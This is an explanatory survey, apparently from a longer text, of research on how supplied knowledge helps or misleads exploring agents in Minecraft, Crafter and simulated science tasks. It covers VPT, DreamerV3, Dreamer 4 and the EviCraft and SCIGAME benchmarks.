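An agent that starts Minecraft without such knowledge can fail at the first step. With the normal mouse and keyboard controls, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing a tree. An agent that attacks at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used video to supply the missing behaviour. They recorded the screens and keypresses of paid Minecraft players and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer from video which keys a player pressed. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with the inferred keypresses, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

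By itself, the imitator played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. But it was a useful starting point for the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the agent played ten-minute games and received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The results depended heavily on where the agent started:

- From a random policy, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
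- From the imitator, it learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but it never learned to smelt iron.
- From an imitator with extra training on videos of the early game, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent.

People with the same goal and time limit managed these last three in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of games.

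The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so the extra training added no new information. It made useful behaviour more likely, which should help, according to the theory of coverage in the previous section. Baker and colleagues suspect that the original imitator smelted iron too rarely for reinforcement learning to reinforce it.

The agent could also forget what it had learned from the videos. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised it for drifting from the pretrained policy. Without this penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, probably because the agent lost later skills while still practising earlier ones.

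Pretraining made the task possible, but the agent still needed extensive trial and error. The reinforcement learning stage took about 1.3 million games, which is about 194,000 hours, or 22 years, of play at 20 frames per second.

### Adding crafting recipes

In 2023, Nottingham and colleagues combined the video-trained network with crafting recipes. Their agent, DECKARD, gets the recipes from Codex, an early OpenAI language model for code. Codex predicts the ingredients and tools for 391 items, and DECKARD arranges the items in a graph of their dependencies.

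The agent then alternates between two phases. In the "Dream" phase, it uses the graph to choose what to try next. For example, if it can already make planks and its goal is a wooden pickaxe, it will try to make sticks and ignore doors. In the "Wake" phase, it gathers the ingredients and tries to make the item. If this works, it marks the step as verified and corrects the recipe where necessary. If it keeps failing at every item it chooses from the graph, it explores more widely from the items it can already get.

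DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with the recipes and 32 million without them. Both versions started from the video-trained network, so the twelvefold saving comes from the recipes alone. Most of the saving came from skipping skills the agent didn't need. Without recipes, it trained separate policies for collecting fifteen materials on average, whereas with them it trained only the policies it needed, such as those for logs and cobblestone.

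The saving was smaller when the agent had no target and tried to discover as many items as possible, which makes sense because such an agent can ignore less. Without recipes, it took about twice as long to learn that mining cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe.

The recipes made learning faster, but the agent reached the same final success rates with or without them. Even with the recipes, it had to learn by trial and error how to find and collect materials, although crafting took only one action once it had the ingredients.

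Only 55 per cent of Codex's recipes were exactly right, or 69 per cent of those for tools. Wrong quantities did little harm, since the agent often collected more than it needed. Codex also predicted that players can pick up glass without crafting it, and the agent discovered and corrected this error.

Nottingham and colleagues then tested larger errors by starting with a correct graph and adding or deleting requirements. The agent still learned to make a stone pickaxe sooner than it did without recipes. But the results varied widely because some requirements matter much more than others.

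### Finding diamonds without human recordings

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent can find diamonds without imitating people, although VPT failed when it started from random. The paper's algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The agent collects experience in the game and practises inside the model's predictions. In each of the ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

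The number of steps is a better measure of how much the agent explored than the time it took to find its first diamond. Scientific American (2025) reports that time as around nine days of continuous play, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert. But nine days is also how long a whole training run took on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once.

Finding one diamond is much easier than finding diamonds reliably. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that after 100 million steps the agent got diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of its games of up to 30 minutes.

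DreamerV3 also relied on a good deal of supplied knowledge, none of it from recordings. The agent received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, which gave it an outline of the crafting sequence. It saw an exact count of everything it carried and chose from only 25 actions, some of which crafted an item in one step.

The researchers also made blocks break within a few steps instead of hundreds. Hafner and colleagues calculate that, at normal speed, an untrained agent facing a block of wood would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of breaking it. They accept that no agent could discover this behaviour without some prior knowledge of how people use computers.

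Three other algorithms had the same rewards and shortcuts. None found a diamond, though some got as far as an iron pickaxe. A better algorithm can therefore replace some of the knowledge that a weaker one needs.

Knowledge might have saved less exploration in older experiments if the agent without it had used a newer algorithm. For example, the algorithm in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) set a record on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, with a reward of 69.66 per cent after only 1 million steps.

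### Learning only from other people's play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) removed the agent's exploration of the game altogether. Its agent, Dreamer 4, enters the real game only for the final test. Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of play that Baker and colleagues had recorded from their paid players. It first trains a world model on the recordings, then learns to imitate the stretches in which people completed one of 20 tasks, and finally practises by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

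Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour test games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and got diamonds in 0.7 per cent. The researchers also trained Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, to imitate the same recordings, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Practice inside the world model gave the largest improvement over imitation on the hardest items.

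Dreamer 4 used roughly 30 times less data than VPT, if we count the 70,000 hours of filtered internet video on which Baker and colleagues trained their imitation model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap state a factor of 100 because they count all 270,000 hours of video from before filtering.

People had already done much of the exploration, and Dreamer 4 did the rest inside its learned world model. The recordings of human play are even longer than the 1,400 hours that DreamerV3 played. But with recordings, no half-trained agent has to act in the real environment, which matters most for robots. Dreamer 4 also had help with planning during the test, from a fixed sequence of prompts that specified which item to pursue next.

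An agent that practises only in a world model can't discover where the model is wrong. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap suggest adding small amounts of real experience to correct such errors.

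### A team that already knew the game

When *Nature* published the DreamerV3 results in April 2025, Jeff Clune, one of the VPT researchers, named killing the Ender Dragon as an even bigger target for AI, according to an article reproduced by Scientific American. The dragon is Minecraft's final opponent, and reaching it requires a long series of steps in three different dimensions of the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported that four agents had killed it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world.

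Each agent used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to write short programs, run them in Minecraft and read the results as text. The researchers gave the team a goal but no strategy, though the model had already learned a lot about the game from its training data. The agents also used Mineflayer, a software library that handles actions such as digging and crafting, plans routes and reports blocks hidden behind solid rock.

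With this help, the team had diamonds within two hours. Knowledge of the game also shortened the search for the stronghold, an underground structure that contains the portal to the dragon. An item called the Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent used this fact to estimate the stronghold's location by throwing two Eyes from different places and calculating where their paths crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room.

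Even so, the agents did a lot of trial and error. Before the win, they ran 2,783 programs, of which 22 per cent ended in an error, and died 605 times, mostly to monsters. Each player died about once every 11 minutes. They came back to life each time, but lost time and often their possessions. The model use cost only about $520 at list prices.

Some of this exploration taught the agents about their tools. After 19 minutes, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items, and 655 of their later programs included a fix for it.

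Knowledge in a model's weights doesn't save any exploration until the model uses it. The agents spent some of the run rediscovering things that the model had probably read about. The fight against the dragon took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon alone killed agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, almost eight hours after the team had opened the portal, one agent pointed out that crystals on top of the surrounding pillars kept healing the dragon, which is a fixed rule of the game.

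The run can't show how much exploration the model's knowledge saved, because there was no comparison team without that knowledge. It was also a single run, on Easy difficulty. Faldor and colleagues mention two other projects that recently killed the dragon, but with different help. One gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other used Peaceful difficulty and a world already known to suit fast play.

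### Why these results do not fit on one scale

It is tempting to rank the agents by how long they played:

| Agent | Main supplied knowledge | Its own play | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video, rewards for items | 194,000 hours | Almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | Rewards for 12 items, simple crafting, fast digging | 1,400 hours | 0.4% of games of up to 30 minutes |
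| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play, order of tasks | None | 0.7% of 60-minute games |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Pretrained model, Mineflayer | 27 hours for each of four players | Within two hours, in one run |

The agents played versions of Minecraft that were too different for their step counts to be compared directly. In figures compiled by Nottingham and colleagues, learning to make a stone pickaxe took DreamerV3 6 million steps, DECKARD without recipes 32 million, and VPT, which was trained on videos of people playing, 2.4 billion. These gaps probably reflect differences in the agents' controls and game settings. DreamerV3 had 25 actions and blocks that broke quickly, while DECKARD had thousands of possible key combinations and crafting actions, and VPT had to craft by moving items around with a mouse.

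A "trial" also means something different for each agent, so a count of 2,783 programs can't be compared with 100 million steps. One DreamerV3 step lasts a twentieth of a second. A typical program in the Gemini run lasted 33.5 seconds, and one could send a player to a place and have it mine all the iron nearby.

The best evidence comes from comparisons that keep the interface the same, such as DECKARD with and without recipes. Even then, the interface may supply more knowledge than the experiment measures. For example, DreamerV3's interface made digging faster, which gave the agent a realistic chance of breaking its first block of wood, but no count of human data includes this change.

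## Does knowing where ores are found remove the need to search?

Knowing the depth at which an ore forms shortens the search but does not remove the need to search. In the EviCraft benchmark (November 2026), agents with the same written advice about ore depths found diamonds more than twice as often when their tools also let them see through rock.

### What the depth leaves open

The height limit for diamonds rules out about four-fifths of a world's 384 layers, but it doesn't show where to dig in the remaining 80. Diamond ore is also more often buried or underwater than exposed to air, according to Minecraft's changelog for version 1.18.

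A square of land 128 blocks on each side contains about 6.3 million block positions from top to bottom, of which 1.3 million are below height 16. Even a single layer has 16,384. A tunnel one block wide and two high across the whole square removes or exposes only about 1,000 blocks.

The agent doesn't have to check every position, because most regions contain more than one diamond. How long it has to search depends on how common the ore is and how much of it is visible.

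### The same advice with different tools

In EviCraft, a language model plays Minecraft by writing short programs that call tools, such as one that tunnels until it reaches a given type of block. Yi and colleagues gave the same agents two versions of these tools in the same worlds:

- **Sight-only tools** use a record of what the agent has seen or touched. The agent sees up to 64 blocks in all directions and identifies every visible block correctly, but the record drops a block after 20 seconds out of view.
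- **Hidden-block tools** use everything the game has loaded around the agent, including ore inside solid rock. This covers at least 64 blocks horizontally and the full height of the world. Standard Minecraft tool libraries work this way.

With either version, the agent can consult the same handwritten skill library. It lists the depths at which ores form and says to use branch mining for diamonds, which means digging a series of side tunnels at a suitable depth. The benchmark's rules allow general knowledge like this but forbid facts about a particular test world, such as where its ore lies. The hidden-block tools therefore give facts about the particular world to an agent that already has the general knowledge.

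Each model played 50 one-hour games with each version, five in each of ten worlds. Its score was the value of the most advanced milestone it reached, from 10 points for a log to 300 for activating the portal to the End, where the dragon lives. A diamond was worth 150.

Three mid-sized models found diamonds in 32 to 40 per cent of games with sight-only tools and in 76 to 94 per cent with hidden-block tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models tested, reached 72 per cent with sight-only tools. But it obtained obsidian, the next hidden resource, in only 12 per cent of games with those tools, compared with 82 per cent with hidden-block tools.

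The mid-sized models had plenty of time to search. With sight-only tools, they typically obtained an iron pickaxe with 44 to 49 minutes of the hour left. Doubling the time to two hours raised the diamond rate of one of them, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, from 32 to 46 per cent. The same model had reached 90 per cent in one hour with hidden-block tools.

The weakest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gained little or nothing from hidden-block tools. It rarely made an iron pickaxe, so it usually could not mine a diamond even when given its location.

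### Is the rock really the obstacle?

The two versions of the tools also differ in range and memory, so Yi and colleagues varied these separately. Removing only the line-of-sight rule from the sight-only tools closed 93 per cent of the score gap for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 96 per cent for GLM 5.3 Flash, another of the mid-sized models. Limiting DeepSeek's hidden-block tools to a radius of 32 blocks preserved 98 per cent of its gap. Letting its sight-only tools retain every block they had recorded raised its score by one point.

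The pattern was similar in a separate task, in which agents collected as many types of item as they could in two hours. For every model except the weakest, hidden-block tools increased the number of item types that depend on underground resources by 27 to 93 per cent. The number of types made from surface materials changed by between −5 and +20 per cent.

These results show that the agents' main difficulty was finding things behind rock, but they don't isolate the value of knowing ore coordinates. An agent that can see through rock also learns about caves, lava and monsters and can plan its route around them.

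### Searching at the right depth

To separate searching from the rest of the game, Yi and colleagues split the game into eleven stages and ran DeepSeek v4.1 Flash 30 times on each with each version of the tools. The agent started every stage with the equipment it needed, and a death ended the run. In five stages it had nothing hidden to find, and in another five it had to locate something:

| What the agent had to do | Successes with sight-only tools | Successes with hidden-block tools |
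|---|---|---|
| Five stages with nothing hidden | 148 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
| Find iron and make a pickaxe | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Find diamonds and make a pickaxe | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Find obsidian | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Find a fortress in the Nether | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Find and activate the End portal | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| All five search stages | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 |

In the diamond stage, the typical sight-only run went down to height −55 and covered 163 blocks. Although this height is close to the best depth for diamonds, the agent still failed in 19 of 30 runs. With hidden-block tools, the typical run went down only to −32 and covered 66 blocks. The agent knew where a diamond was, so it could go straight there even at a less promising depth.

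Better searching would have helped the model. Of thirty human volunteers who knew the basic rules of Minecraft, 22 completed the diamond stage with the same tools and the same sight-only information. Part of their advantage may come from the format, since they saw the information as a three-dimensional picture and the model received it as data. The other eight volunteers ran out of time, so knowing generally where ores are found didn't make the search trivial for humans either.

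A general fact about where ore is found is nearly enough for iron when the agent can keep searching. The agent failed half of the isolated iron runs, which lasted ten minutes and ended if it died. In the full one-hour games, where it respawned after dying, it made an iron pickaxe 92 per cent of the time. Iron is common and often visible in cave walls, so an agent that goes underground and keeps looking will usually find some.

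Searching also exposes the agent to danger. Of DeepSeek's 109 failures with sight-only tools in the five search stages, 76 were timeouts and 33 were deaths. In the fortress stage, DeepSeek died in 19 of 30 runs with sight-only tools and in 7 with hidden-block tools. GLM 5.3 Flash died in 28 runs with sight-only tools and in 11 with hidden-block tools.

However, knowing where a place is doesn't make it safe. DeepSeek died more often with hidden-block tools than with sight-only tools in the obsidian stage (8 deaths against 3) and the End portal stage (6 against 1), perhaps because it reached dangerous places more often. In the one stage that tested mainly combat, it started inside a fortress with weapons and had to kill blazes, which shoot fireballs. It succeeded in 2 of 30 runs with sight-only tools and 7 of 30 with hidden-block tools, and died in all the others.

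### How much is the depth fact itself worth?

EviCraft measures how much local facts help an agent that already has the general ones. None of its main experiments removed the depth fact, so it doesn't measure how much that fact helps.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer. Yi and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a simpler agent program that had no skill library and made one tool call at a time:

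| Agent program | Diamonds with sight-only tools | Diamonds with hidden-block tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main program, with skill library | 32% | 90% |
| Simpler program, same high-level tools | 20% | 76% |
| Simpler program, basic tools only | 30% | 84% |

Without the written advice, the agent still found diamonds in 20 to 30 per cent of games using only what it had seen. That is 2 to 12 percentage points lower than with the advice, but the difference does not measure the effect of the advice alone. The simpler program also had different prompts and could not combine several tool calls in one script, and Yi and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores between the programs. The model had probably also learned the depths of Minecraft's ores in pretraining, so removing the skill library would not have removed that knowledge.

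An older experiment suggests that the general fact can matter a great deal. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) describes a language-model agent that had ten minutes to find a diamond. Giving the agent a knowledge base raised its success rate sevenfold, to 35 per cent, and the researchers attribute the rise to the information about depth. But the knowledge base also contained crafting recipes and advice on getting cobblestone efficiently. Some of the gain probably came from the recipes, because the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond.

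To isolate the effect of knowing the ore's depth, researchers could move the ore to an unfamiliar depth, so that the model could not rely on its memory of the game, and tell only half of the agents the new depth. If they also gave half of each group tools that reveal hidden blocks, the experiment would show how much each kind of information helps with and without the other.

### Searching with less need for game knowledge

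If agents failed to find things mainly because they lacked general facts about Minecraft, they should do well on tasks that require few such facts. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on such tasks. It started with 3,382 Minecraft tasks and used a language model to remove those that a person who had never played the game could not work out, which left 1,497. The filter was fairly generous about what counted as common sense. For example, its instructions included mining diamond ore because people would expect rarer materials to lie deeper.

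The researchers combined the remaining tasks into chains of up to four steps but told the agent only the final goal. For example, the agent might have to work out that it needs a tool before it can mine a certain block. It had three minutes and saw the game through images. The scenes were small, designed to keep everything within about 20 blocks of the starting point.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models tested, completed 77.7 per cent of the single-step tasks but only 23.9 per cent of the longer ones. It completed 12.3 per cent of the four-step chains. If each step had been as easy as a single-step task and independent of the others, it would have completed about 36 per cent. The model may have failed more often because it had to work out the missing steps, find its way between them, or both. Ju and colleagues had people classify this model's failures, and the most common problem was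 navigation.

More time would probably not have helped much. The model's successful runs took an average of 73 steps out of a possible 1,800, or about seven seconds, and tasks it hadn't solved early usually stayed unsolved. In one example, it failed to collect a piece of coal after two seconds, walked away and got lost.

These results suggest that agents can struggle to explore even when specialist knowledge matters little. They isolate searching less well than EviCraft does, because an agent that works from images can also fail to recognise what it sees. They come from models available in May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

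### How tools can hide a failure to search

An agent whose tools can detect hidden blocks can appear to be good at searching when the tools have found the ore for it, as with the mineBlock command. For example, EviCraft's tunnelling tool checks its records for the target before it breaks the first block. If those records include hidden blocks, the tool can return the ore's coordinates immediately.

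Restricting what the model sees does not solve this. Yi and colleagues limited agents' observations and direct questions about the world to what the agents had seen, but still let their tools read hidden blocks. That tool access alone recovered 70 per cent of the score gap for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and raised its diamond rate from 32 to 80 per cent. It recovered 98 per cent of the gap for GLM 5.3 Flash.

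Much of DeepSeek's advantage came from the tunnelling tool. In 737 of 851 calls, the tool gave it the coordinates of a target before breaking any block. Blocking this lookup reduced DeepSeek's diamond rate from 80 to 62 per cent.

The problem affects well-known Minecraft agents. Yi and colleagues read the published code of Voyager, Odyssey, ADAM and MineLand, in which language models play the game through tools, and found that all four choose targets with a function that ignores line of sight. ADAM and MineLand limit what the model itself sees, though. The Gemini 4 Argon team of Faldor and colleagues had the same kind of help from Mineflayer.

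Differences between tools can also reverse a ranking of models, so a leaderboard that doesn't account for the tools can place weaker searchers first. When all the models had sight-only tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15 to 18 points more than the mid-sized models. But the mid-sized models with hidden-block tools scored 14 to 23 points more than Kimi with sight-only tools.

Yi and colleagues turn their criterion of two worlds with identical evidence into a practical test. In one pair of worlds, the player stands in a closed stone room, and a diamond lies behind the wall at one of two places. A fixed script calls the tool that collects diamonds. The sight-only tool collected nothing in either world, while the hidden-block tool collected the diamond in both. The script involves no language model, so benchmark designers can run this check before they test any agents.

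## What happens when the supplied knowledge is wrong?

Wrong knowledge can delay learning or prevent it. If acting on a false belief produces evidence against that belief, the agent loses some time and then recovers. But a false belief can also keep the agent away from the evidence that would correct it, or make the agent discount that evidence. The agent may then never recover, which is called lock-in.

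### False praise and false warnings

Take the mining agent that chooses between two caves. It knows that cave A yields 0.5 per visit. According to its manual, cave B yields 0.9, but the true figure is 0.2. Suppose the agent gives the manual the same weight as n earlier visits. After k real visits, its estimate of B is on average

(0.9n + 0.2k) / (n + k)

This falls below 0.5 once k exceeds 4n/3. An agent that gives the manual the weight of 30 visits therefore abandons B after about 40 visits, losing 0.3 on each, or 12 in total.

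Suppose the manual is wrong in the other direction, so that B yields 0.8 but the manual lists it as 0.2. A greedy agent then stays with A forever, as it did earlier after one unlucky trip to B. Even giving the manual very little weight doesn't help, because the agent never gathers any experience of B to outweigh it.

False praise therefore tends to correct itself, while a false warning does not. Optimistic starting values encourage exploration for the same reason.

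Some random exploration makes this lock-in temporary. An agent that picks a cave at random 10 per cent of the time chooses B on about one visit in twenty. It needs about 30 visits to B before its estimate passes 0.5. That takes about 600 visits in all, over which the agent loses about 170 in reward.

Random exploration helps much less in long tasks. Suppose an agent has an instruction for each of the 20 choices in the silent lock and, at random, does the opposite of its instruction on average once in 20 choices. If one instruction is wrong, a try succeeds about once in 53. With three wrong, it succeeds about once in 19,000, and with five wrong, about once in 7 million. An agent that guesses every choice succeeds about once in a million, so a list that is three-quarters right can be worse than no list. The agent with five wrong instructions would still open the lock eventually, but that could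 take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

### A plan with flags that do not exist

*Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) reports a delay of this kind in an agent with a partly wrong plan. The agent walks through a maze of rooms, collects flags and takes them to an exit. When it reaches the exit, the episode ends and it receives 100 points for each flag.

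The agent also receives a potential-based bonus for following a plan such as "go to room A, take flag A, go to the exit". The potential rises with each completed step. Even with a correct plan, the agent still has to learn how to get from room to room and where the flag is in each room.

The researchers then gave the agent plans that listed one, two or three flags that did not exist. Their worked example shows why this does so much damage. The plan sends the agent to room C for a flag that isn't there, and then to room A for a real one. Every later step requires the agent to be carrying flag C, so the agent can never complete any of them. The bonus draws the agent to the empty room, where its potential is highest, and the agent loses some of that bonus when it leaves to get the real flag.

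With these plans, the agent performed below its best through all 50,000 episodes, and its behaviour hardly changed after the first 5,000. Potential-based bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the agent didn't find that policy, even though it chose a random action 10 per cent of the time throughout.

Efthymiadis and colleagues did not test an agent without a plan in this experiment, but they cite earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko in which a flawed plan was sometimes worse than none.

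Their repair lets the agent check the plan against its experience. The agent keeps a confidence value for each flag, based on how often it has found or failed to find it. When the value drops below 0.3, the agent searches the room where the flag should be, trying every move from every square. If it doesn't find the flag, it deletes the flag from its knowledge and computes a new plan. After a few hundred episodes, the repaired agent performed as well as one that had the correct plan from the start. The repair also helped when the plan listed as many as eight flags that weren't there.

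The conditions were favourable, though, because a search of the room settles whether the flag exists, and the agent ran in a simulator, where it could jump back to earlier squares during the search. Efthymiadis and colleagues also left out other kinds of error, such as missing steps or steps in the wrong order. A plan that omitted a real flag would be harder to repair in this way, because the agent would have no failures to count.

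### A familiar game with different rules

A language model's own knowledge can be wrong for the environment it is in. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mars* by altering Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe.

They changed three groups of rules:

- **Terrain:** where materials occur and what is safe to walk on. Lava may be harmless, for example.
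- **Survival:** how creatures behave and what food and drink do. Cows may attack the player.
- **Tasks:** what the player gets from each material and what each object costs. Mining stone may yield diamonds, and a table may cost diamonds instead of wood.

Automated checks made sure that a player could still complete every achievement. An agent earned 1 point for each achievement, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gained and minus 0.1 for each point it lost.

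One of the agents used GPT-4, which wrote out its reasoning between actions. GPT-4 correctly answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about the normal game. Its prompt included a warning that some of the rules were different.

The researchers also tested DreamerV3, the algorithm that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. They trained one copy from scratch in each altered world for a million steps. They also took a copy trained only in normal Crafter and tested it in the altered worlds without further training. The table shows the average rewards.

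| Rules changed | GPT-4 agent | DreamerV3, trained in the same world | DreamerV3, trained in normal Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Tasks | 5.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Survival and tasks | 1.5 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| All three | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

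The GPT-4 agent's reward fell from 7.7 to 0.7 when all three groups changed. DreamerV3's reward also fell, from 11.5 to 5.1, when it trained from scratch in the altered world. It had no prior knowledge of Crafter to mislead it, so the altered world must also be harder to learn, and wrong knowledge can't explain all of the GPT-4 agent's drop.

Added difficulty is a less convincing explanation in the world where only survival and task rules changed. When DreamerV3 trained in that world, it earned a reward of 9.6, nearly as much as in the normal game, but the GPT-4 agent earned only 1.5. However, DreamerV3 had a million steps to learn from, while the GPT-4 agent had access to only a short stretch of its recent history. An agent with no beliefs about the game might also have done badly with so little experience.

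Tang and colleagues therefore gave the GPT-4 agent the true rules of this world. Its score, which combines the success rates for all 22 achievements and gives more weight to the rare ones, rose from 1.3 to 9.2 per cent. Its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, closing a little over half of the gap to its reward in the normal game. The remaining gap could come from the world's difficulty or from the agent's failure to use the rules.

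The most direct evidence of harm comes from a small experiment in the appendix, in which the researchers added the rules of normal Crafter to the agent's prompt. In the normal game, this raised its reward only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.9, probably because GPT-4 already knew most of the rules. In the world with altered task rules, where the added text was false, it lowered the reward from 5.0 to 1.8. The model and the game's rules were the same with and without the text, so added difficulty can't explain the drop.

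In worlds where only terrain or survival rules had changed, the text did no such harm. The agent's reward rose slightly, from 7.4 to 7.8 and from 6.4 to 7.0. One possible reason is that an agent can often see that a statement about terrain is false, for example when the trees are next to sand, but it has to try a recipe to find out that the recipe is wrong.

People who know the normal game can adapt to the altered ones. Tang and colleagues invited skilled Crafter players, who reached rewards of 16 to 18 after five practice games. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers tested it with very limited memory, so the ways it failed are of more lasting interest than its scores, which are weak evidence about current agents.

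### How an agent misses contrary evidence

In one of the altered worlds, a player can mine a diamond block by hand and receives coal. The GPT-4 agent showed lock-in through a false warning here. It assumed that it needed an iron pickaxe, as in the normal game, so it didn't try mining the block by hand, although a single attempt could have corrected the assumption.

Even when the agent got the evidence, it did not always learn from it. It once mined a diamond block by accident and received coal, but still recorded the rule that mining a diamond block gives a diamond. In another case, it correctly noted that a table requires two diamonds, but then planned to collect more wood for the table. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model often retrieved what it already knew when it should have reasoned from what it had seen.

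Memory can make such errors last longer. Another version of the agent kept a library of plans that had worked. In a world where wood comes from grass, it planned to mine a tree, hit grass by accident and got wood. It then stored "mine the tree" as a successful plan and used it again.

The library helped slightly in the normal game, where the agent that used it earned 8.0 and the simpler agent earned 7.7. When the task rules were altered, the agent with the library earned 1.5, compared with 5.0 for the simpler agent. The researchers think that planning several steps ahead also made the agent with the library less adaptable.

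Making this agent write down general rules after each part of a task raised its reward from 1.5 to 5.6 when the task rules were altered. But even after five games, at most 68 per cent of the rules it wrote down were correct, and it had found at most 28 per cent of the true ones. When all three groups of task rules changed, it earned only 0.1.

### Real and altered scientific laws

An agent can do badly in an altered world because its knowledge misleads it or because the world is harder. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate these causes, using both laws that models know and laws they have not seen.

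In one benchmark, a language model has to work out the formula behind a simulated experiment. It does this for a real law and for an altered version of it. For example, a pendulum's period normally depends on its length and not its mass, but in the altered version a heavier pendulum also swings more slowly. The prompt includes a warning that the world may not follow familiar laws.

The benchmark has 20 famous laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Those recent relations should therefore not be in the models' training data, and any drop in success from altering them should come mainly from the altered formulas being harder. If altering a famous law lowers success by much more, misleading knowledge of the original law could explain the difference.

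Without any observations, the nine models gave the exact formula for an average of 30 per cent of the famous laws and for none of the recent ones.

In the main test, each model received four fixed observations. Zhao and colleagues state that exact success fell from 58.6 per cent to zero on famous laws and from 21.3 to 8.9 per cent on recent ones. The results they list for the individual models give slightly different averages:

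| Law | Exact formula | All predictions close enough |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, real | 52.4% | 83.5% |
| Famous, altered | 0% | 13.7% |
| Recent, real | 17.0% | 52.5% |
| Recent, altered | 8.6% | 25.8% |

Altering a recent law roughly halved the models' success on both measures. If altering famous laws had caused only the same proportional loss, the models would have found the exact formula 27 per cent of the time and made good predictions 41 per cent of the time. They did much worse, which fits the researchers' conclusion that familiar knowledge hindered the models.

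But the comparison doesn't prove that the knowledge did active harm. A model that has memorized the pendulum law can use it to fill in what four observations leave open. When the law changes, the model loses this help, so it could do worse even if the memorized law doesn't lead it to a wrong answer. A model that had never been trained on pendulums might also fail to work out the altered formula from four measurements. To measure the harm, we would need to know how well such a model does on the same altered law.

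The researchers also altered the two sets of laws differently, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They list three changes for each famous law, such as a new exponent and an interaction between two inputs, but usually only one or two for each recent law. So the altered famous laws may simply be harder to recover.

In an easier version of the task, the model receives both formulas and has to decide from the observations which one applies. The share of cases with good predictions fell from 89 to 64 per cent on famous laws and from 57 to 45 per cent on recent ones. The fall is still larger on famous laws, but the difference is much smaller than in the main test. This suggests that much of the collapse in the main test came from having to derive an unfamiliar formula from very little data.

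The models also differed greatly in how well their predictions followed the evidence. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra made good predictions for every altered famous law in this easier version. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 45 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent when the law was real.

A strong model can overcome most of the problem with more evidence. With four fixed observations, GPT-6 Astra made good predictions for altered famous laws 20 per cent of the time. When it could choose its own experiments and continue until it was confident, it did so 95 per cent of the time. If wrong knowledge caused the earlier failures, it only delayed the model. Even then, the model found the exact formula in only 1.7 per cent of cases, perhaps because strong models often fit the data with a polynomial instead of looking for the underlying law.

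The delay can be long. On recent laws, successful runs most often took 3 to 6 experiments when the law was real and 9 to 64 when it was altered. The models had no memory of these laws, so the extra experiments were probably due more to harder formulas than to false beliefs.

Choosing experiments didn't help every model. GPT-5.6 Terra made good predictions for 31 per cent of the altered recent laws when it was given fixed observations, but for only 6 per cent when it chose its own experiments. Choosing also made it worse on the real versions of these laws, so it seems to have been poor at choosing experiments in general.

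Terra's explanations gave little sign of these failures. A grader, GPT-6 Astra, scored them 0.815 out of 1 on average, while Terra's numerical predictions averaged only 0.060. To find out whether an agent has corrected a false belief, it is therefore safer to test its predictions than to ask it what it has learned.

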